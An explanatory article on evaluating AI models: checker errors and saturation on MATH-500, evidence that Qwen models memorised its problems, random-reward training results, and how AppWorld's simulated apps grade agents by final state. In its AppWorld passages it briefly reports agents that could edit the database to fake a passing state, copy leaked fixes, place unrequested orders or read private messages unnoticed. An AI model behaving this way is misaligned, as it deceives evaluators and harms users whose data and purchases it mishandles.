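Checkers seem to reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on a DeepSeek model's answers to MATH problems, using GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct. The checkers accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected 5% to 8% of the right ones. At that rate, a model that solved every problem would score 92% to 95%. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that one version of the original MATH checker produced more false acceptances and more false rejections than some alternatives.

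Researchers have not settled on one answer checker. *Auditing the Judge* (November 2026) uses a matching rule that still misses some equivalent answers.

### Where MATH-500 came from

MATH-500 is a by-product of an OpenAI experiment. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer, using about 800,000 human judgements on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Collecting so many judgements meant using the same 7,500 training problems repeatedly, so the model might have learned those particular problems rather than how to check mathematics in general.

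To reduce this risk, the researchers moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested only on the other 500. They chose the 500 uniformly at random, and their charts show roughly the same mix of subjects and levels as in the full test split. Nobody removed unclear problems or wrong answers, so MATH-500 is not a cleaned version of MATH in the way that SWE-bench Verified is of SWE-bench.

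For a model trained on only the original 7,500 problems, a MATH-500 score is a fair estimate of its score on all 5,000 test problems. If a model also trained on the other 4,500, its score on the full test is an unreliable measure of how well it solves new problems, because nine-tenths of the test was in its training data. Its MATH-500 score still covers only problems it didn't train on, but it had 60% more training problems from the same source. If it beats a model trained on the original split, the extra training data may be the reason.

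The documentation for *PRM800K*, the published set of human judgements, warns that its split is nonstandard. Anyone who trains a model on the full set adopts this split. When a developer does not disclose a model's training data, readers can't tell whether the model was trained using this split.

The subset became known through a score of 78.2%. The system generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the step-checking model selected the one to submit, so this score is not a single-attempt pass rate either.

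### The Level 5 subset

Epoch AI instead used all 1,324 Level 5 problems in the test split, because leading models had not yet saturated them and running them cost less than running all 5,000. A random subset includes easier problems too. If MATH-500 has the same mix as the full test split, only about 132 of its 500 problems are Level 5. The same model will therefore usually score higher on MATH-500 than on the Level 5 set.

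Testing only on Level 5 problems also does not prevent contamination from training on the 4,500 moved problems. About 90% of the Level 5 test problems should be among them, so a model trained on the whole PRM800K set would be tested mostly on problems from its training data.

Epoch AI checks each answer using text comparison, algebra software and an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its charts normally use the AI model's verdicts. An AI judge can recognise answers written in unusual ways, but only if it has enough mathematical skill. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, compared two AI judges on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Switching judges changed which of five leading models ranked first. Mathematicians then reviewed a sample of GPT-5's answers on which the judges disagreed. Excluding faulty problems, the older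 judge was wrong in more than 96% of those cases, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. MATH's answers are generally simpler, so the choice of judge probably matters less there.

### From 7% to saturation

The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had been trained on millions of mathematics exercises. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was given only eight example problems in its prompt, scored 5.2%. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that the researchers calculated a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that progress would require better methods as well as larger models.

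Writing out a solution did not help those early models. GPT-2's score fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it had to show its working before answering, perhaps because one mistake led to others. Later models gained much more from reasoning at length. Vals AI's *MATH 500* page lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 76.8% without extended reasoning and 91.6% with it. This fits the 2021 conclusion that better methods were needed, though the later models were also larger and had trained on far more mathematics.

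On MATH-500, Vals AI measured 75.2% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 90.4% for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 96.4%, followed by Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%. Two problems out of 500 separated these three models, a difference of 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of chance of about 1.6 points either way. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

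MATH-500 is still useful for checking whether a change has damaged a smaller model. The model developer Liquid AI continues to run it, with five attempts per problem. But parts of it are now too easy even for small models. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) leaves out Levels 1 and 2 because its starting model had already solved every problem in them.

### What the last few points measure

Published scores for the same model differ more between sources than the leading models' scores differ from each other. The second-to-last column comes from Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page, and the last from *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models.

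| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | *LLMs4All* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 99.4% (high reasoning setting) | Not given |
| o3 | 94.6% | 99.2% | Not given |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.2% | Not given | 97.3% |
| o1 | 90.4% | Not given | 97.9% |

Differences in the prompt, reasoning setting, length limit and checker could all contribute to these gaps. The problems may also differ, because Vals AI says it sampled 500 problems from MATH but does not say whether they are the ones Lightman and colleagues kept.

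Some failures are certainly the models' own mistakes. In an example from Vals AI, a model had to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. It correctly reduced the sum to 3 plus three other terms, which it calculated as roughly 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. These add up to 9, but the model wrote 8 and answered 11 instead of 12.

Nobody seems to have published a count of wrong reference answers in MATH. The people who judged solutions for PRM800K could report a problem as broken, but the documentation doesn't give a total. Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that MATH is likely to contain some errors. In their Omni-MATH review, Ballon and colleagues traced 11 of 100 sampled disagreements between the judges to wrong or incomplete reference answers. The Stanford AI Lab reports that earlier research found 88 flawed questions in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Correcting that benchmark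 moved DeepSeek R1 from third-lowest to second place.

Faults in a saturated benchmark or its grader can account for nearly all the remaining failures. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026), experts reviewed 152 failed answers from three physics benchmarks and attributed 148 to such faults.

GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH-500, failing about three of the 500 problems, which suggests that wrong reference answers are rare, unless the model had memorised some of them. But if five of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect solver would score 99.0%, while a model that had memorised the answer key could score 100%. Above about 95%, a lead of a point or two may reflect a better checker, a few bad problems or leaked answers as easily as better mathematical ability.

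### What a final answer leaves out

MATH gives full credit for a right answer with wrong reasoning. One problem is to find the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a > b > 0 and ab = 8. The expression equals (a − b) + 16/(a − b), which is never less than 8. GPT-2 reached 8 through invalid steps, and its answer would still pass. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that benchmarks like this may not test mathematical reasoning at all, because mathematics has valued proof over bare assertion since Euclid. That goes too far for MATH, since thousands of varied answers are hard to guess, but a MATH score can't show whether a model can write a sound proof. Full marks at the 2025 IMO, by contrast, required every step of a proof to be correct and properly supported, as Pandit, Xu and colleagues note in *Hard2Verify*.

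MATH also does not test research. Its problems are short, someone has already solved them, and each has a short final answer. A researcher may have to choose the question, work on it for months and find out that the first approach fails. MATH can measure little further progress of any kind, since GPT-5 already scores within a point of the maximum.

Developers and testers have moved to harder problems, and AIME exams were one early replacement. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which avoids most disputes about equivalent forms. In the Qwen3 experiment, replacing text comparison with algebra software raised AIME scores by only 1 to 3 points, compared with 18 to 23 on MATH-500. But a year's AIME has just 30 problems, so each one changes the score by more than 3 points. According to Ballon and colleagues, the saturation of MATH and similar tests also prompted the creation of FrontierMath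 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics and other subjects. Both are still scored on final answers. To test longer work, Artificial Analysis now runs Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out 70 research tasks from mathematics and other sciences at a command line. Each task has its own set of tests.

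## Testing whether MATH-500 leaked into training data

MATH's problems and worked solutions have been public since 2021, so a model trained on web text may have seen the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues set aside. An odd training result in 2025 gave researchers a reason to check whether this had happened.

### Random rewards that raised scores

Developers often train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes solutions with right answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the checking program with much worse ones. One gave each solution a 50% chance of being rewarded, whatever its answer. Another rewarded only solutions with a particular wrong answer.

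They tried these rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model that Alibaba built for mathematics. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards carry no information about which solutions are right, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random and wrong rewards. The effect on the Qwen model was also much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data. Rewards that didn't depend on the right answer changed its score on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points, or about one problem in 30.

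The starting score of 49.4%, measured with Qwen's default prompt, was misleadingly low. The same team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that one worked example in the prompt raised the model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%.

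Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the model solved 72.2% of the problems without further training when they left out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. This is slightly above the 70.8% it reached after training on random rewards. Much of the training may just have got the model used to a prompt format it handled badly, but that doesn't explain how it could already solve 72% of the problems.

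### Completing a problem from its opening words

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had already seen the MATH-500 problems. To test this, they gave it the first part of each problem and let it continue. They then counted how often it wrote the missing text word for word and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors above 1. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, including the number 2²⁴, and answered 7. Given the same words, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question about divisors, with five multiple-choice answers, and chose one.

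The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench has 100 problems and came out after the Qwen2.5 and Llama models.

| Model | MATH-500, 80% shown | MATH-500, 60% shown | MATH-500, 40% shown | LiveMathBench, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 56.4% | 43.6% | 27.4% | 0% |
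| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0% |

Some endings are easy to guess, such as a stock phrase about how to express the answer, and all four models completed 3% to 5% of LiveMathBench problems when shown 80% of the text. But guessing can't plausibly account for a completion rate of 54.6% with only 60% of each problem shown. A benchmark's age alone doesn't explain a high rate either. MinervaMath dates from 2022, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 problems from the first 60% of the text.

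The answers are harder to interpret. With 60% of each problem shown, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4%. But Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% correctly when shown the full problems, so its score could hardly fall. Its chat-trained version is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6% correctly with the full problems and 15.0% with the shortened ones, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters.

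The word-for-word completions are strong evidence that many MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. Researchers still disagree about whether this leak caused the gains from random rewards.

### Recall or existing skill

On average, random rewards lower a solution's probability as often as they raise it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of each token. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping never stops it from rising. Training therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

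Wu and colleagues argue that the model was likely to write memorised answers. Shao and colleagues point instead to useful habits, such as writing Python code as part of a solution even though nothing runs the code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions containing code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training.

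Wu and colleagues reasoned that if skill explained the gains, random rewards should also help on problems that could not have leaked. They generated arithmetic expressions at random, some with 5 steps and some with 10, and used 700 of each kind for training and 300 for testing. The answers often had many decimal places, so a model would almost never have earned an all-or-nothing reward. They scored closeness instead:

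r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the right answer and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 99.5 scores about 0.75.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced marginal gains at most. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, performance collapsed.

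These results don't rule out mathematical strength as the explanation, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Newness is not the only difference between the long decimal arithmetic problems and MATH-500. The model also assigned much lower probability to the digits it wrote, so clipping had little to amplify whether or not anything had leaked. New competition problems about as hard as MATH's would have been a better control.

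Later studies give mixed evidence. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the leakage explanation. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on wrong rewards, it assigned higher probability to MATH-500's answers but lower probability to the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo models, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues also found neurons in the Qwen model whose activity they could adjust to raise or lower its performance on leaked problems. However, they treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also happen if training had brought out a skill.

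Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that either clipping or leakage explains the gains from random rewards. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and scores often rose when they switched it off. Random rewards also raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model trained on a stronger model's solutions from 65.6% to 76.6%, before training broke down. A smaller Qwen-Math model did not make similar gains, although it may have seen the same leaked problems. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more because they produce fewer wrong solutions for a random reward to reinforce. However, the Llama result does not rule out leakage, because they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and the stronger model it learned from show contamination on MATH-500.

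In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that leakage isn't necessary. They tested OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, using copies of the model saved at two points in its original training. Both copies then trained on the same solutions with the same random rewards. The later copy's score rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier copy started at 2.5% and never finished above 14.0%. The 80.0% run was exceptional, since the later copy gained only 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which set of solutions it trained on.

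In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Some runs raised the model's score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The model had no real questions to recall answers to during training, so random rewards must be able to bring out something more general than recall.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open. Leakage probably contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, since the model can recite many of the problems and gained little on AIME 2025. But AIME problems are also harder, and according to Chen and colleagues, that would reduce the gains too.

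### Altered problems

A model that can recite a problem may still be able to solve it without relying on memory. Researchers can test this by changing the problem so that the memorised answer is wrong, as Lai and colleagues did with some of DS-1000's questions. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each of 279 Level 5 problems from MATH. The simple version has a different answer but can be solved with the same method. The hard version changes only a few words or numbers, but the original method no longer works.

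| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

A model that relies on memorised answers should do worse even on the simple version. MetaMath-13B fits this pattern on problems from MATH's training split, where its score fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on the simple versions. On problems from the test split, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the simple versions.

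Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the chat-trained version of the model that reproduced more than half of the MATH-500 endings from memory, lost only 7 points on the simple versions. That drop is slightly larger than chance would easily explain with 279 problems. The chat-trained version seems able to solve most of these problems without the memorised answer, at least when the method stays the same.

Earlier models did much worse when only the numbers changed. Huang and colleagues cite Functional-MATH, a 2024 benchmark on which models up to GPT-4 lost 58% to 80% of their original scores. They see the smaller drops in their own tests as a sign of progress, though newer models may also have trained on more variations of the same problems.

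A model that has memorised methods rather than answers should do well on the simple version and badly on the hard one. In one original problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. In some attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved for the original condition and answered 1/12.

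But the hard versions are harder by design, so, as with DS-1000's harder rewrites, we can't tell from the size of the drop how much is due to memorisation and how much to added difficulty. Individual mistakes can sometimes reveal memorisation. When a hard version asked for the smallest n that satisfies an equation, o1-mini listed several values in 5 of 20 attempts. The original problem, which wasn't in the prompt, asks for all values of n. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation. The samples are small, and the attributions depend on the researchers' judgement.

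### Other model families and closed models

The evidence of leakage is strong for Qwen2.5 and the base versions of Qwen3 (the models before chat training), but much weaker for Llama 3.1. When shown 80% of the text, Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500 problems but only 5% of LiveMathBench problems. The gap may reflect some exposure to MATH-500, or MATH-500 problems may just have more predictable endings. Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorisation in OLMo-2.

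None of these studies ran the completion test on a closed frontier model, and a low completion rate on one would be weak evidence against leakage. The test relies on a model continuing raw text, but companies usually offer closed models only after training them to answer users. Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the shortened problems before this chat training and 7.4% after it. The training may have erased some memorized problems, but it probably also made the model less likely to continue a question instead of answering it.

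The closed models in MATH-Perturb are also old. The steady scores of o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on the simple versions suggest that these models didn't depend on memorised answers, but they could still have seen the problems. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from 2025 competitions. It found substantial progress on these new problems and signs that contamination had affected older benchmarks. A model that can solve new competition problems can probably solve most of MATH-500 without help from memory, so a leak could add only a few points to its score.

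Developers could measure the effect themselves. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose adding some test problems to the training data a known number of times. The developer can then use those problems to calibrate an estimate of what the model has memorised, and correct its test score. In simulations, simple versions of this method needed no more than ten planted examples for calibration. Outsiders can't use it to check a closed model, because it requires control of the training data.

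## AppWorld: a simulated set of phone and web apps

SWE-bench, DS-1000 and MATH reuse problems that people had published, usually with solutions. Trivedi, Khot and colleagues (2024) invented nearly everything in *AppWorld*: simulated versions of nine everyday apps, about 100 fictitious people who use them, and 750 tasks in which an agent acts for one of those people.

The apps imitate Amazon, Gmail, Spotify, the payment service Venmo, Splitwise (which tracks shared expenses), the to-do list Todoist, a note-taking app, a phone and a file system. None of them connects to a real service. The agent operates them by calling any of 457 functions (APIs), without a screen. Each function does one thing, such as logging in, listing past orders or sending an email.

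Many tasks need information from several apps. In one example from *AppWorld-UL*, an extension of the benchmark (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a user has asked coworkers by email and friends by text message to recommend musicians. The agent has to find the replies in both apps and follow the recommended artists on Spotify.

### One task from request to verdict

One example request, from a talk by Trivedi, is to return the last shirt the user bought on Amazon and order it again one size larger. Such tasks often take more than 15 function calls and 80 lines of code, according to the summary in CAMEL-AI's *Live Talk on "AppWorld"*.

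In the usual scaffold, the agent writes a piece of Python code, AppWorld runs it, and the agent sees the output before it writes the next piece. The prompt doesn't describe all 457 functions. It names a few that let the agent look up which apps exist, which functions an app has and how to call each one. A successful run could go like this:

1. The agent looks up Amazon's functions and logs in to the user's account.
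2. It goes through the past orders, one page of results at a time, until it finds the most recent shirt, a medium.
3. It finds the same shirt in large and checks that it is in stock.
4. It requests a return for the medium shirt, puts the large one in the cart and places the order.

The run makes two main changes to Amazon's database: a return linked to the old order, and a new order for one large shirt. The grader compares the databases from before and after the run. According to *HyperAgent* (Zhai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), its tests check that the requested changes happened, that no unintended ones did, and, if the user asked a question, that the answer matches the reference.

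Now suppose the user had already left a kettle in the cart. An agent that orders the whole cart does everything the user asked for but also buys the kettle, so the grader fails the run. Trivedi and colleagues call such side effects collateral damage.

Real agents make this kind of mistake. *Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) used AI judges to review 417 AppWorld runs by GPT-4o in a scaffold called CUGA. The judges reported orders placed from carts that held unrelated items, emails sent without their attachments, and code that ignored later pages of results. They grouped the problems by type but did not count how often each type caused a failure.

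### What the final state reveals

The grader checks only the result, so agents can use different methods. An agent can order the large shirt before or after returning the medium one, and can do both in one long program or in twenty short steps. This avoids the main fault of SWE-bench's narrow tests, which reject correct code if it uses a different function name from the one in the tests.

The benchmark's developers also wrote a solution program for each task, which must pass the tests. This proves that the task is possible, as a gold patch does in SWE-bench, but the tests may still reject other reasonable ways of carrying out the request.

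Grading by final state also misses some problems. An agent that reads private messages it has no reason to open changes nothing in the database, so the comparison can't detect it. The comparison also can't detect a mistake that the agent fully reverses before the end. That seems fair when the agent briefly puts an item in the wrong cart, but less fair when another person might have noticed the mistake in the meantime.

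### Completing tasks and completing scenarios

The 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios, each with three variants. A scenario is a template, such as a request to buy a shirt, with blanks for the colour and size. A program fills in the blanks, chooses a user and adjusts that user's data, so the variants are the same kind of request in different circumstances.

AppWorld has two metrics. Task goal completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every test. Scenario goal completion is the share of scenarios in which the agent passes all three variants of the task. Scenario goal completion can never exceed task goal completion and is usually much lower.

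The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AppWorld Normal* page gives both metrics for the easier of the two test sets, which has 168 tasks in 56 scenarios. Its top three entries all use GPT-4o but have different results. The counts below are calculated from the page's percentages.

| GPT-4o entry | Tasks passed | Scenarios completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82 (48.8%) | 18 (32.1%) | $122 |
| Second | 75 (44.6%) | 13 (23.2%) | $225 |
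| Third | 57 (33.9%) | 15 (26.8%) | $20 |

The first agent completed 32.1% of the scenarios. If it had passed each task independently with a probability of 48.8%, it would have completed only 0.488³, or 11.6%, so its passes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Even so, 28 of its 82 passes came from scenarios where it failed at least one variant.

The second entry passed 18 more tasks than the third but completed two fewer scenarios, so their order depends on the metric. A difference of two scenarios out of 56 could easily be luck. But about half of the second agent's passes came from scenarios it completed, compared with almost four-fifths of the third's, so the third was more consistent on the kinds of request it could handle. Scenario completion is the more useful figure for someone who plans to give an assistant the same kind of job every week.

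Clustering also makes scores less certain. For an agent that passes 85% of the 168 tasks, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way. If the agent always passed or failed the three variants together, there would be only 56 independent results, and the interval would be about 9 points either way. The actual interval is somewhere between these two.

### The splits, and why the development set has two sizes

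AppWorld has a training split, a development split for trying out agents, and two test splits. The original benchmark and the version researchers can download differ slightly:

| Split | Scenarios | Tasks as published | Tasks in the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 35 | 105 | 90 |
| Development | 20 | 60 | 57 |
| Test-normal | 56 | 168 | 168 |
| Test-challenge | 139 | 417 | 417 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 732 |

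The release figures for training and development come from *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The release is missing 15 training tasks and 3 development tasks, both multiples of three, so it probably leaves out six whole scenarios. However, *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 90 training tasks but 60 development tasks. This discrepancy affects comparisons on the development set but not published test scores, because the test splits are the same size everywhere.

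The challenge tasks need longer and more complex sequences of actions, and some involve apps that never appear in the training tasks. An agent that has learned how the training apps work must then learn a new one from its documentation. GPT-4o's best scaffold passed 30.2% of the challenge tasks and completed 13.0% of the scenarios, according to the leaderboard's *AppWorld Challenge* page. (That page also describes the tasks as testing code quality and documentation, which AppWorld's grader does not check.)

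An "AppWorld score" may refer to either test split or to both together. The challenge tasks count for 71% of a combined score, so GPT-4o's 30.2% on those tasks and 48.8% on the other split combine to 35.6%.

### Protection against leaks

The agents that copied SWE-bench fixes found them on GitHub, where real developers had published them. AppWorld's shirt return is fictitious, so the web would have no solution to it unless someone posted one. The agent also doesn't need web access, because all nine apps run inside the simulation.

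AppWorld also runs the agent's code in a restricted Python interpreter. Ordinary Python can open files and change data directly, so an agent using it might bypass the apps and edit the database to produce the required final state without doing the task.

The remaining danger is that someone publishes the answers. Successful runs contain working code for the test tasks, so they could serve as an answer key. The task data comes in encrypted files, and the official results repository, *appworld leaderboard*, also stores agents' outputs in encrypted bundles. StonyBrookNLP, the Stony Brook University research group that maintains the repository, tells participants not to post unencrypted outputs publicly.

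Encryption keeps the text away from the automated programs that collect web pages for training data, but people can still read it because the repository includes directions for downloading and viewing other participants' outputs. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page uses decrypted bundles to show which tasks each agent passed, and lists the results with the tasks' original instructions. Those instructions are therefore public, though an instruction alone is much less useful than a solution.

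The appendix to *AppWorld-UL* is another small leak, because it prints modified instructions from challenge scenarios in plain text, with short descriptions of what the tests check. A model trained on that paper would learn something about a few test tasks, but not the code to solve them.

A more serious uncertainty is that AI developers can train on the public training tasks, or on similar tasks of their own, without announcing it. This is legitimate, because the training split exists for this purpose. But when a table lists a closed model as untrained, it means only that the researchers who tested it did not train it themselves.

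### Scores of agents without AppWorld training

In 2024, GPT-4o had the best results, scoring 49% on the normal tasks and 30% on the challenge tasks. GPT-4 Turbo came next with 33% and 18%. The agents in the following table all use models with unchanged weights. Except for the GPT-4o row, the scores come from a comparison by Pu and colleagues, who used the official leaderboard and published papers up to August 2026.

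| Scaffold | Model | Normal: tasks | Challenge: tasks | Normal: scenarios | Challenge: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSAY | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.3% | Not given | 75.3% | Not given |
| ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | Not given | 70.3% | Not given |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.2% | 57.3% | 64.3% | 39.6% |
| CUGA | GPT-4.1 | 73.2% | 57.6% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 48.8% | 30.2% | 32.1% | 13.0% |

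ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent writes code and reads the output. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that loop raised the score by 35 points. Adding ASSAY, which manages a collection of written skills for the agent, raised it by only 5 more. ACE also keeps written notes from experience. Such agents can learn from earlier tasks even though the model doesn't change, so the distinction between trained and untrained agents isn't entirely clear.

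Pu and colleagues list one much higher result, for HCL-GP, a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. It passed 98.2% of the normal tasks and 98.3% of the challenge tasks. But it works on the variants of a scenario together and debugs its programs during the test, so its scores aren't comparable with those of agents that attempt each task separately. Still, very few tasks can be impossible if nearly all of them have a program that passes. Some tests may be too strict even so, since debugging can help a system meet an odd requirement.

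Few leading models have official scores. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 14 entries cover only four models, the newest from May 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of the official results covers eight models, and the newest closed one is GPT-4.1, from April 2025. For newer models, readers depend on papers whose authors chose their own test conditions.

Cheng and colleagues provide the widest recent set, from October 2026. These are pass rates on all 585 test tasks combined:

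| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 77.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.2% |

For each task, the researchers gave the agents a list of relevant functions that they had prepared and checked in advance, so the agents didn't have to find the right ones among 457. But each run had to end within 30 turns, which may have cut off some slower agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at medium reasoning effort.

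A second result for GPT-5.5 suggests that the help was not the main reason for its high score. Chen and colleagues measured it at 85.3% on 102 challenge tasks, which is lower than 91.1%, but these tasks are harder and the sample is small. GPT-5.5 completed 24 of the sample's 34 scenarios (70.6%). AppWorld is therefore close to saturation by task completion, but scenario completion can still separate strong models somewhat. None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the leaders on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026.

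### What training on 90 tasks can do

Researchers often use AppWorld to test methods for training small models. CANOPY, developed by Pu and colleagues, is the best of the trained agents in their comparison. It uses the open model Qwen3-14B.

| Trained agent | Model | Normal: tasks | Challenge: tasks | Normal: scenarios | Challenge: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANOPY | Qwen3-14B | 86.9% | 67.6% | 80.4% | 50.4% |
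| ESAT | Qwen3-14B | 75.2% | 58.5% | 63.6% | 47.5% |
| SAGE | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 50.1% | 60.7% | 32.4% |
| LOOP | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 47.2% | 53.6% | 28.8% |

Without training, Qwen3-14B averaged 32.4% on the normal tasks and 19.7% on the challenge tasks. The trained version averaged 83.2% on the normal tasks and 66.1% on the challenge tasks over four runs, with the same limits on steps and text.

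CANOPY uses reinforcement learning, like the MATH-500 experiments with random rewards, but here only a pass from the grader earns a reward. In each round of training, the model attempts each of the 90 tasks 32 times. If all 32 attempts fail, or all 32 pass, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that task in that round. For a task that the model passes with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a pass and a fail is

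1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model passes a hard task 5% of the time, eight attempts give a useful comparison in 34% of rounds, and 32 attempts do so in 81%. LOOP's developers had dropped the hardest training tasks because they seemed to do harm. Pu and colleagues argue that the tasks seemed harmful because LOOP's training used small groups of attempts. When Pu and colleagues dropped the hardest tasks from their own training, the score on the normal tasks fell by 6.0 points.

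Reducing the group from 32 attempts to eight lowered the score by 16.4 points. Some of that drop probably occurred because the model was also trained on only a quarter as many attempts. Each of these experiments was a single training run. The full training took 90 rounds and 259,200 attempts, or 2,880 per task.

The model's score rose almost as much on the challenge tasks (46 points) as on the normal ones (51 points), even though the challenge tasks include apps it had never used in training. It must have learned something more general, rather than just memorising the few tasks it had practised so much. What it learned may still be specific to AppWorld, whose apps share the same kind of documentation and the same way of calling functions. Pu and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench, but with a different model and different training tasks, so that experiment doesn't show whether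 practice in AppWorld helps anywhere else.

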